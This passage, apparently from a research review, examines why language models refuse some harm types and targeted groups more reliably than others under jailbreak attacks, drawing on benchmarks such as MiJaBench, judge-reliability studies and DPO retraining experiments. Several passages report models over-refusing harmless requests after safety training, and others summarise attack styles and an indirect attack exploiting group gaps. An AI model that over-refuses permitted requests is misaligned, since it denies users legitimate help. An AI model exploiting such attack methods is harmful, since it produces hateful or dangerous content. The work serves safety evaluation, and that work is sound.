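Recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, Llama apparently still detected much of the harm in the disguised requests it answered. Training emphasis and recognition are also hard to separate, since a model may have learned to recognize violent requests from extra training on them.

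#### Judged differently

Differences between harm types could also come from how judges label the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judge models on answers to adversarial prompts and found that their accuracy varied by subject and was often close to chance. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six widely used models judged about 350 safety prompts in six languages and were less reliable on nuanced or regulated subjects than on obvious harms.

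The choice of judge can change a result considerably. Park and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 100 answers. GPT-4 wrongly counted 4.8% of failed attacks as successes, while a search for typical refusal phrases wrongly counted 53.2%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that such choices affect conclusions about both how strong an attack is and how well a defense works.

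The MLCommons benchmark's definition of an unsafe answer also depends on the harm type. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself can be the harm, so a model can violate the rules without giving instructions. Without attacks, the unsafe rate averaged 16.3% for these five types and 6.8% for the other six. Some of the apparent weakness on less severe harms may therefore come from the scoring rules.

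Child sexual exploitation is an important exception, because lenient scoring can't explain its low unsafe rate. It had the lowest rate under attack even though the rules for it are stricter than for other harm types and don't excuse material presented as fiction.

The judge's errors are harder to assess. On a set of human-labeled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The 37.9% rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have labeled at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, about twice the 18.65% it labeled unsafe under attack.

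A smaller error could still matter. Suppose the judge flagged 15% of safe answers to attacks and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If the attacks had no effect and the true rate for violent crimes stayed at 1.56%, the judge would flag about 16% of answers, nearly the rate in the table. The same error explains the result for sexual content less well, because the true rate would have had to fall from about 20% to 4% under attack to produce the reported 17.67%.

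Human labels for each harm type would show how much of the pattern comes from the judge. MLCommons has 859 labeled answers, but they come from only 15 requests, little more than one per harm type.

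## Adversarial prompts: differences between targeted groups

The MLCommons benchmark treats hate as a single harm type, so its results can't show whether a model refuses to attack one group but agrees to attack another. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tests for such differences with MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese. Each prompt is designed to make a model write hateful text about one of 16 minority groups.

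### The MiJaBench benchmark

The English prompts start from hateful statements in ToxiGen, a large machine-written collection covering 13 minority groups. The Portuguese prompts start from ToxSyn, a similar collection covering nine. Brito and colleagues drew 2,000 statements for each group in each language so that no group would dominate the average. A language model then rewrote each statement as a prompt, using one of 21 kinds of setting and one of four styles of attack. Every group got the same mix of attack styles.

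The team tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. Twelve were open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main measure is the defense rate, the share of prompts to which a model gave a safe answer. An answer that contains the hateful text counts as a failure even if the model adds a warning.

Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. To check these verdicts, human experts labeled 2,112 answers. The majority verdict matched the human label for 91.3% of the English answers and 89.6% of the Portuguese ones. The sample contains 96 answers per group in each language, enough to show whether the judging was much less accurate for one group than for others, but the researchers report agreement only by language.

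### The best- and worst-protected groups

On average, the models gave safe answers to 25% of the English prompts and 24% of the Portuguese ones. The table shows how many percentage points each group's defense rate was above or below these averages. The last column gives the English defense rates of GPT-4o mini, the model with the widest gap between groups.

| Targeted group | English, all models | Portuguese, all models | GPT-4o mini, English |
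|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12 | +5 | 54% |
| LGBTQ+ people | +7 | +3 | 36% |
| Muslims | +5 | +2 | 34% |
| Latinos | +2 | – | 25% |
| Mexicans | +2 | – | 27% |
| Jewish people | +1 | +4 | 41% |
| Middle Eastern people | 0 | – | 25% |
| Asians | 0 | – | 27% |
| Native peoples | −2 | −1 | 23% |
| Women | −3 | +1 | 23% |
| Chinese people | −6 | – | 20% |
| People with mental disabilities | −8 | – | 12% |
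| People with physical disabilities | −8 | – | 16% |
| Disabled people in general | – | −4 | – |
| Immigrants | – | −3 | – |
| Elderly people | – | −7 | – |

In *The Selective Safety Trap*, GPT-4o mini gave safe answers to 54% of the prompts about Black people and 12% of those about people with mental disabilities, a gap of 42 points. The largest gap in an earlier abstract of the study was 33 points. A single model can change the largest gap, so the averages are a better guide.

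Chance explains little of the pattern. When Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts, a group's deviation within one model typically varied by about 2 points either way. But the models weren't all weak on the same groups. Llama-3.3-70B protected Chinese people least, at 33%, and Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better than its own average on mental disability.

Defense rates varied more by attack style than by targeted group. Average rates ranged from 7% to 39% across the four styles and from 17% to 37% across the English groups. The 21 settings made little difference, with rates between 22% and 28%.

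MiJaBench doesn't include the same requests without an attack. A low defense rate for a group could therefore mean that its protection was weak from the start or that the attack weakened it more than it did for other groups.

### Larger models and equality

Brito and colleagues report that larger models protect groups less equally. They measure inequality as the standard deviation of the defense rate across groups. In Qwen3, the average defense rate rose from 2% in the model with 1.7 billion weights to 16% in the one with 32 billion, while the standard deviation rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

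Part of this increase is a floor effect, because a model that almost never refuses can't have refusal rates that differ much between groups. With 2,000 prompts per group and a defense rate of 2%, chance alone would produce a spread of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2000), or about 0.003. The small model's spread of 0.004 is therefore mostly noise.

Comparing the spreads in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, removes much of the floor effect. For small differences around an average rate p, the conversion is approximately

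spread in log-odds ≈ spread / [p(1 − p)]

This gives a log-odds spread of 0.004 / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.20 for the small Qwen model and 0.062 / (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.46 for the large one. The spread grows fifteenfold in percentage points but only a little more than twofold in log-odds. If the log-odds spread had stayed at 0.20, the large model would have had a spread of about 2.7 points instead of 6.2. By this estimate, about two fifths of the increase in points comes from the rate rising from near zero, and the rest is a real widening.

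The estimate is rough because it depends on the 2% defense rate. Judges that disagree with people on about one answer in ten can't measure so low a rate precisely.

The table gives the same comparison for the other two families. Some of the spreads are calculated from each group's rounded defense rates, so small differences between spreads mean little.

| Model | Average defense rate | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
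|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 9.4 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 10.3 | 0.41 |

In each family, the spread between groups was wider in the largest model than in the smallest, in both percentage points and log-odds. In Gemma, however, almost all of the increase in the log-odds spread came between 1 and 4 billion weights. From 4 to 27 billion, the spread grew by more than half in percentage points but hardly changed in log-odds.

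The floor effect can't explain the increase in Llama, because even the smallest model was far from the floor. But the Llama models come from three releases, which may differ in training as well as size.

Although inequality increased, every group's defense rate in all three families was at least as high in the largest model as in the smallest. Brito and colleagues describe Qwen's protection of disabled people as stagnating at 7% to 8%, but the smallest model's rate was about 2%.

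Model size is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps between targeted groups. Llama-3.2-1B refused more attacks than the much larger Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, and its refusal rates varied less between groups, in both percentage points and log-odds. This suggests that training matters more than size.

### Smaller gaps in Portuguese

In Portuguese, the advantage for Black people fell from 12 points to 5, and the disadvantage for disabled people fell from 8 points to 4. Average defense rates were almost the same in the two languages, so a floor effect doesn't explain the difference.

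The order of the groups was broadly similar in the two languages. Across the seven groups that the study compares in both, the rank correlation was 0.86, and Black people ranked first and disabled people last each time. Jewish people moved up from fourth to second, and women went from slightly below average to slightly above it.

Brito and colleagues suggest that models learned the English pattern from English safety data and apply it less strongly in Portuguese. But the Portuguese prompts come from a different set of statements, written for Brazilian culture. If those statements varied less in hostility between groups, the gaps would be smaller even if the models treated both languages the same way.

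The averages also hide large changes in individual models. Gemini's defense rate fell from 58% in English to 34% in Portuguese, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 36% to 64%. The increase is surprising, since models usually refuse less often outside English. Llama may have written more irrelevant or confused answers in Portuguese, which the judges would have counted as safe.

### Memorized protections or different prompts

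Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorize protections for particular groups instead of learning a general rule against hate. They suggest that safety data concentrate on groups that are prominent in American public debate. Their example is that models protected Mexicans better than Chinese people, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. They did not examine any model's training data, so this emphasis in the data is an assumption.

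Differences between the prompts could produce part of the ranking. Each group in MiJaBench has its own 2,000 source statements, so the prompts vary in more than the group they target, unlike the two requests the paper uses to illustrate its argument. One statement claims that Asians can't swim but are good at martial arts, and a model might be less likely to refuse a prompt based on that stereotype than one based on a call for violence. If statements about disabled people are more often condescending than openly hostile, models would refuse fewer of those prompts regardless of how they were trained. The human reviewers confirmed that the prompts had harmful intent but did not rate their severity.

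The results for Black people fit this explanation. They were the most or second-most protected group, counting ties, in every model except the smallest Qwen, which hardly protected anyone. Models from four developers could agree on this because the prompts about Black people are the easiest to recognize as hateful, though the developers may also have emphasized the same groups.

The results for Jewish people are harder to attribute to the prompts. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B received the same prompts, but GPT-4o mini's defense rate was 13 points above its own average and Llama's was 8 points below its own. The two models must differ in some way, such as in their safety data or pretraining text. In the researchers' DPO experiment, protection also extended to a group left out of the training data, so models aren't limited to memorizing groups.

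#### Harmless prompts as a control

MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge. A high defense rate on prompts targeting Black people could therefore mean that a model avoids the subject altogether, as GPT-2 often did in Chehbouni and colleagues' study.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* provides part of the missing control because it tested models without an attack, on about 251,000 ToxiGen texts, half hateful and half harmless. Both tests included Llama-3.1-8B, so its results can be compared group by group.

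| Targeted group | Harmful answers without an attack | Defense rate on MiJaBench |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.05% | 60% |
| Black people | 0.15% | 56% |
| Muslims | 0.04% | 52% |
| Women | 0.20% | 45% |
| Jewish people | 0.19% | 39% |
| People with mental disabilities | 0.06% | 34% |
| People with physical disabilities | 0.07% | 32% |
| Chinese people | 0.17% | 31% |

Without an attack, Llama rarely gave a harmful answer about any group, and it did slightly better for disabled people than for Black people. Under attack, it protected disabled people much less than Black people. This suggests that the gap arises mostly because attacks weaken protection more for disabled people, not because their protection was weaker to begin with. But the comparison is loose, because it is easier to reply safely to a hateful text than to refuse a disguised request to write one.

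The differences in the first column are also too small to rank the groups. They come from about 4 to 20 harmful answers per group, and a second judge found ten times as many harmful answers from this model overall.

Llama refused 8.6% of the harmless texts, with the highest rates for texts about Jewish people (16.3%) and Latinos (11.5%). Under attack, its defense rate was 4 points below average for Jewish people and 2 points above average for Latinos. In this model, a tendency to refuse whenever a group is mentioned doesn't explain which groups are best protected.

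The audit's detailed results don't support its broad conclusion that models consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people. The clearest failure was in one model, Airavata-7B, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful texts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% overall. In most of the other models, the rates for disability were close to or below average.

### Prompts that differ only in the group

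A fairer comparison uses the same wording for every group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 group names into 800 harmful requests that could apply to anyone, giving 32,800 prompts. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. The groups cover gender, sexual orientation, religion and nationality but not race or disability, so the results can't confirm which groups MiJaBench found best and worst protected.

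The models still treated groups differently. All three refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and unusually often when the target was Mexican. They were least protective of Taoists among religions, and of Americans, Canadians and French people among nationalities. Gemini and Llama also refused more often to attack transgender people than men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders.

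The wording was identical, so differences in the source texts can't explain these results. The results loosely fit the emphasis hypothesis, since the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF also mentions Muslims and Jewish people more often than the helpfulness part does. But nobody knows whether the three models learned from that dataset or a similar one.

Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups in 400 of the requests. When they paired a well-protected group with a poorly protected one, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the well-protected group. Naming a well-protected group seems to make a model more cautious about the whole request, as we would expect if models react partly to particular words.

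Unequal refusal rates can be justified. The same accusation can do more harm when it repeats a slander that has led to persecution, so a model might reasonably be more cautious about Jewish people than about the French. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how severe each request was for each target.

Protecting some groups more than others can also leave the better-protected groups exposed. In a test on Llama, an indirect attack that exploited the differences between groups succeeded in about 90% of cases, according to two human reviewers. Some of the successes were milder than the original text, and the reviewers often disagreed about these.

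Terms for marginalized groups do not always make a model more careful. The Decoder's *LLMs are easier to jailbreak using keywords from marginalized groups, study finds* describes a 2024 study in which attacks on GPT-4o were more likely to succeed with such terms than with terms for privileged groups. More training attention to a group could thus strengthen protection against one kind of prompt while creating a weakness to another.

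### Groups that researchers study less

Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Benchmark*, come closest to comparing groups by how much attention they have received. They divided eight BBQ categories into well-studied biases (gender, race, religion and nationality) and less-studied ones (age, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status). They took about 1,200 ambiguous questions from each set and had a language model write new scenarios for them, also meant to be unanswerable.

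The eight models guessed more often on the new versions than on the original questions. They also did up to 14% worse on the less-studied categories than on gender and race. One explanation is that models have learned to handle familiar questions about familiar groups but not the general rule that they shouldn't guess.

The researchers divided biases into well-studied and less-studied based on a survey of published research and their own reading, not on any model's training data. Research attention can be a poor guide to training, as the earlier counts for fraud and hacking showed.

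Some of the new questions may also have been answerable. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues kept only scenarios that three judge models considered unanswerable, then had two people check 600 items. They agreed with the judges on 89% and 79% of the well-studied items, but on only 84% and 71% of the less-studied ones. If more of the less-studied questions were answerable, some of the answers counted as biased were correct readings of the scenario.

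In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) present CLEAR-Bias, a dataset of 4,400 prompts that test for seven kinds of bias and three combinations, such as ethnicity with socioeconomic status. They wrote 200 basic prompts that ask a model to choose an answer or complete a sentence, then made 21 adversarial versions of each. Biases about age, disability and combined identities were among the most prominent.

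The design of Cantini and colleagues' study makes it hard to compare how much protection each category loses under attack. They attacked a model only on the categories it had handled safely without an attack, so its weakest categories were never attacked. Each category also has only 20 basic prompts, and the adversarial versions repeat their content.

Protection thus looks weak for disability in MiJaBench, CLEAR-Bias and the reworded BBQ questions, and for age wherever these studies include it. But answers about disabled and old people were among the least likely to flip under quantization, so a group with weak protection against deliberate attacks is not necessarily especially sensitive to it.

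Cantini and colleagues also found that some small models were safer than larger ones. Like the result for Llama-3.2-1B, this suggests that training can matter more than size.

### Prejudice based on dialect

All these tests name the targeted group or describe it openly. In an earlier study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models without naming a group. They showed language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked what the writers were like.

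The newer models gave mostly favorable descriptions when asked directly about Black people, but when given only text in African American English, they associated its speakers with negative stereotypes and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death.

Training with human feedback reduced the prejudice that models expressed openly but not their prejudice against African American English. This is consistent with training that concentrated on explicit statements about race, although Hofmann and colleagues didn't count the training examples about race or dialect. The finding also limits what MiJaBench can show about Black people, its best-protected group, because a model that refuses to write hateful text about them may still judge someone unfairly for writing in the dialect.

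## Experiments that change what training emphasizes

Most of the gaps described so far were found in finished models whose training the researchers did not control. A few teams have changed the training and then compared categories, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. But none has trained one model on many examples of a category and another on few examples of the same category, then perturbed both.

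### Leaving out a group or an attack

Brito and colleagues used DPO to retrain a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on preference pairs built from the prompts in MiJaBench, their set of attacks on minority groups. In each pair, the rejected answer was hateful text that Llama had written, and the chosen answer was Gemini's refusal of the same prompt.

One training run left out every prompt about Native Americans. Another left out every prompt that used logical rationalization, an attack that presents a hateful claim as a premise to analyze. The model was then tested on the prompts it had not seen.

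| Left out of training | Defense rate before | Defense rate after | Gain in points | Gain on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 32% | 73% | 41 | 1.1 |
| Logical rationalization | 6% | 39% | 33 | 1.3 |

The model still failed against most of the unfamiliar attacks, but it had started much lower. On the probit scale, the gain for the attack was at least as large as the gain for the group.

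A model that learned protections strictly group by group would not have improved on prompts about Native Americans at all. But the transfer was fairly easy, because the training data still included other ethnic groups and the held-out prompts used the same settings and attack styles as the rest. Brito and colleagues also don't report how the model performs on these prompts when training includes Native Americans. Examples about the group would hardly matter if the model then defended against 75% of the attacks, but they would matter a great deal if it defended against 95%.

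Alternatively, the model may simply refuse more often. Every chosen answer was a refusal and every training prompt was an attack, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests. MiJaBench contains no harmless prompts, so it can't reveal this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless fine-tuning affects safety, describes an extreme case in which a fine-tuned model refused all 200 harmless instructions in a test with the same memorized text. Such a model would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful prompts. The Llama model didn't go that far, since it still complied with 27% of the attacks on Native Americans, but it may now refuse ordinary questions about them.

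Gemini's refusals may also have made the training data uneven. Gemini gave safe answers to about 75% of the English attacks on Black people but only 39% of those on people with mental disabilities. Each training pair needed a refusal from Gemini, so there were probably fewer pairs for people with mental disabilities.

### More topics or more examples

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, varied the number of topics and the number of examples. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests on nine broad topics and disguised them with known jailbreaks. They used six topics for training, including cybercrime, violent crimes and hate, and used the other three (weapons and drugs, non-violent crimes, and health) only for testing. The test jailbreaks also differed from the training jailbreaks.

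The team used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 chat models to prefer safe answers from other models over each model's own unsafe answers. Training on all the available pairs cut attack success on the unseen topics by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved steadily.

The researchers then trained on one, two, four or six topics. Adding topics helped in some cases, but not significantly, and adding examples had a stronger effect. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed safety examples into harmless fine-tuning data. With 150 examples, balancing the harm types lowered attack success on one benchmark from 27.4% to 23.4%. Using 250 randomly chosen examples instead of 150 lowered it to 14.4%.

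The topic experiment favors a largely shared safeguard, because if each harm type had a separate one, examples about hate should do little for requests about weapons. But the researchers tested only topics that were missing from their training data, so they can't say whether a topic with many examples improves more than one with few. Meta and Alibaba had also already given these models safety training, so the test topics were new only relative to the researchers' extra round of training.

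The team also measured over-refusal, which Brito and colleagues did not. After training on about 4,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate reached 35% on the larger of two such test sets after 50,000 examples, but Qwen2.5-72B's rate stayed stable even after 100,000. Some of the extra safety in the Llama models may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

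#### More data within one problem

More examples don't always come with better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, such as deception, social bias and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods and tested them on small open models.

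The researchers could extract the training set size for 1,449 of these methods. The size clearly rose with the score only for power seeking, from an average of 286 examples in the worst tenth of methods to 530 in the best. The rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11 for seven of the ten problems.

This comparison is observational. The better methods also differed in training objectives, settings and data filtering, so adding examples to a fixed method might still help. A separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, suggests that the objective matters more than the data. When agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, even though they could build almost any training data. The figure rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model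 to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% when they could use any method.

The number of examples is thus an incomplete measure of emphasis, because the same data can have very different effects under different objectives.

### Rare and common harm types in one dataset

Kumar and colleagues counted the harm types in their training data and measured how often the trained models failed on each. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safeguards had been removed by others. Before retraining, these models gave harmful answers to 73–94% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

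The researchers wanted to know whether it helps to train on easy examples first. They scored each preference pair with

m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁺)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁻))

where ŷ is the model's own answer before training, y⁺ is the safe answer, y⁻ is the unsafe one, and e turns an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A high score means that the model's answer already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy.

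Staged-Competence divides the preference pairs into easy, medium and hard thirds and trains on them in that order. Within each stage, it introduces the harder pairs gradually. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for DPO. This keeps DPO's loss from flattening, so later pairs still have a strong effect.

The baseline was ordinary DPO, which uses the same preference pairs in random order and keeps one reference model throughout. Both methods used the same number of training steps, except for Yi. The experiment therefore changes how effectively the model learns from the same data. After training, the models preferred safe answers about 2.5 times as strongly as models trained with ordinary DPO.

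The table compares harmful answers for harm types that each make up less than 5% of the training prompts with harmful answers for all other types. Both columns show results after training, so the first column does not show the level before training.

| Harm types | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of training prompts each | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All others | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Gap in points | 13.2 | 3.1 |
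| Ratio | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that harmful answers fell most for the rare types of harm, by 22.2 points compared with 12.1 for the others. But the relative drop was about three quarters in both groups. After the new training, a prompt about a rare harm was still 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful answer as a prompt about one of the others.

Even this ratio depends on an odd category in the common group, prompts labeled "not clearly harmful". These made up 10.6% of the training prompts and had the highest failure rate of any category, 51.8% after ordinary DPO and 32.1% after the new method. Without them, the published rates imply that the common group's failure rate fell from 13.8% to 2.3%, and that the ratio of rare to common failure rates rose from 2.1 to 3.3. On the probit scale, both groups improved by about 0.9, as they would if the new method had widened every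 harm type's margin equally.

#### Does rarity explain the failures?

The results for individual harm types only partly support the emphasis hypothesis. After ordinary DPO, the models failed on 36.2% of fraud prompts and 24.2% of malware prompts, both rare in training, compared with 7.1% of prompts about hate, harassment and violence, the most common type. But they also failed on 21.6% of prompts about illegal activity, which was nearly as common, and on a slightly smaller share of prompts about adult content, which was rare.

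Child sexual abuse is the clearest exception. It had the smallest share of the training prompts, 0.9%, yet the models gave no harmful answers about it after either kind of training. Across the 11 named harm types, the rank correlation between rarity and failure is 0.34, and it rises to 0.78 without child sexual abuse. This result comes from only about two dozen prompts about child sexual abuse, but that is enough to rule out a failure rate like the one for fraud.

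The models may have learned during pretraining to recognize this harm, or some of their original refusals may have survived the removal of the safeguards. Kumar and colleagues don't report failure rates by harm type before retraining, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Political campaigning and professional advice had the highest failure rates among the named types. They may also have had the highest rates before retraining, because many such requests look innocent.

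General over-refusal can't explain the improvement, because the models refused at most 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an over-refusal test, after either kind of training. The new method also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. But the attack results aren't broken down by harm type, so they don't show whether attacks weaken rarely trained refusals more than others.

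The amount of training data greatly affected Qwen's results but hardly changed Llama's. When trained with the new method on half of the pairs, Qwen gave harmful answers to 53.3% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% when trained on all of them. For Llama, the figures were 6.0% and 5.4%. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Effects on other biases

Reducing one bias can also change others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested four ways of reducing bias in ten small models. Two of them removed a bias direction from the model's activations, one edited its weights, and one added instructions to the prompt. Each attempt targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers then measured all four biases. Their main score is

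score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

C is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. An unbiased model has an S of 50. The score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of attempts, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements of other biases.

A model's score can fall because it became less coherent, even if its bias didn't change. With coherence (C) at 90 and stereotyping (S) at 60, the score is 72. If C drops to 80 and S stays at 60, the score falls to 64. The average score for profession fell by 3.16 points when researchers targeted profession and by 3.20 when they targeted race. These similar declines suggest that targeting a category damaged the models generally more than it traded one bias for another. The test also has only 78 items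 on religion, the category with the most extreme side effects.

Preference training may behave differently from these four methods. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, trained models with DPO on pairs from the same stereotype dataset and report that training on a single type of bias can also reduce others. However, DPO on this dataset produced little improvement that could carry over to other types. Across six models, it changed the share of unbiased answers on BBQ by between −4.4 and +6.8 percentage points.

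Chen and colleagues found few trade-offs when agents trained a model with 32 billion weights on ten problems at once, including deception, self-harm and sexual content. Of 340 trained versions, 116 improved on all ten. While 135 did worse at avoiding help with harmful tasks, only two versions failed a check for significant declines on any of the ten problems. The larger trade-off was with helpfulness. The safest version scored 48.0 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

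Training can improve behavior in every category and still leave the same categories weakest. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested several kinds of training against bias in diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words over several steps. Bias fell overall, but the ranking of 11 social categories stayed much the same (correlations of at least 0.72), except in the versions where bias almost disappeared. Age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability had the most bias before training, and the remaining bias was still concentrated in those categories afterward.

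### The missing experiment

To test the emphasis hypothesis directly, researchers would have to vary the number of examples per category and keep everything else the same. They could start with an open model such as Olmo 3 before its safety training and choose four harm types, for example fraud, malware, hate and self-harm. They would then build four training sets, each with 2,000 examples of a different harm type and 200 of each of the other three, so the total stays the same.

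Every harm type would then be heavily trained in one model and lightly trained in three. The key comparison is between models trained on 2,000 fraud examples and on 200, not between fraud and hate. The test prompts, their severity and the judge would be the same for every model, so none of them could explain a difference. Each training set would also need the same number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the test would need such requests to detect over-refusal.

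The researchers would apply each perturbation at several strengths, since a gap can widen under moderate damage and close again under severe damage.

- For compression, they could use round-to-nearest at 8, 4 and 3 bits, because it needs no calibration text that might favor one harm type.
- For fine-tuning, they could train on harmless instructions and test the model at several points along the way.
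- For a change of language, they could use languages the model knows well and have native speakers check the translations.
- For adversarial prompts, they would need both fixed templates and attacks that adapt to the model, since SafeRL's extra training helped against some attacks and backfired against others.

Comparing the models as trained would show how many refusals survive. A second comparison would pair fraud requests that had the same starting margin in the heavily and lightly trained models, to show whether emphasis also reduces the damage. The table gives the results that each explanation predicts for fraud.

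| Explanation | Fraud refusals before the perturbation | Loss from equal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis widens the margin | Higher with 2,000 examples | Same |
| Emphasis also reduces the damage | Higher with 2,000 examples | Smaller with 2,000 examples |
| One safeguard, which any harm type trains equally well | Same | Same |
| Fraud is simply hard to recognize | Low in all four models | Same |

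Suppose the model refuses 97% of fraud requests after training on 2,000 fraud examples and 90% after training on 200, and that compression lowers these rates to 93% and 80%. The losses are 4 and 10 points, but on the probit scale both are about 0.4. The extra examples would have widened the margin without reducing the damage from compression. Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest the same for safety data as a whole.

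The test would need far more prompts than most benchmarks have. Researchers would need about 680 prompts per harm type for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 15%, although testing both models on the same prompts would reduce the number. SORRY-Bench has only ten per harm type. Researchers would also need several training runs with different random seeds.

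Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that DPO on a model with 8 billion weights costs as little as $3, so three runs on each of the four training sets would cost roughly $40. Testing would take much more computing time than training. In their project, training took 45 hours and safety testing took 1,029.
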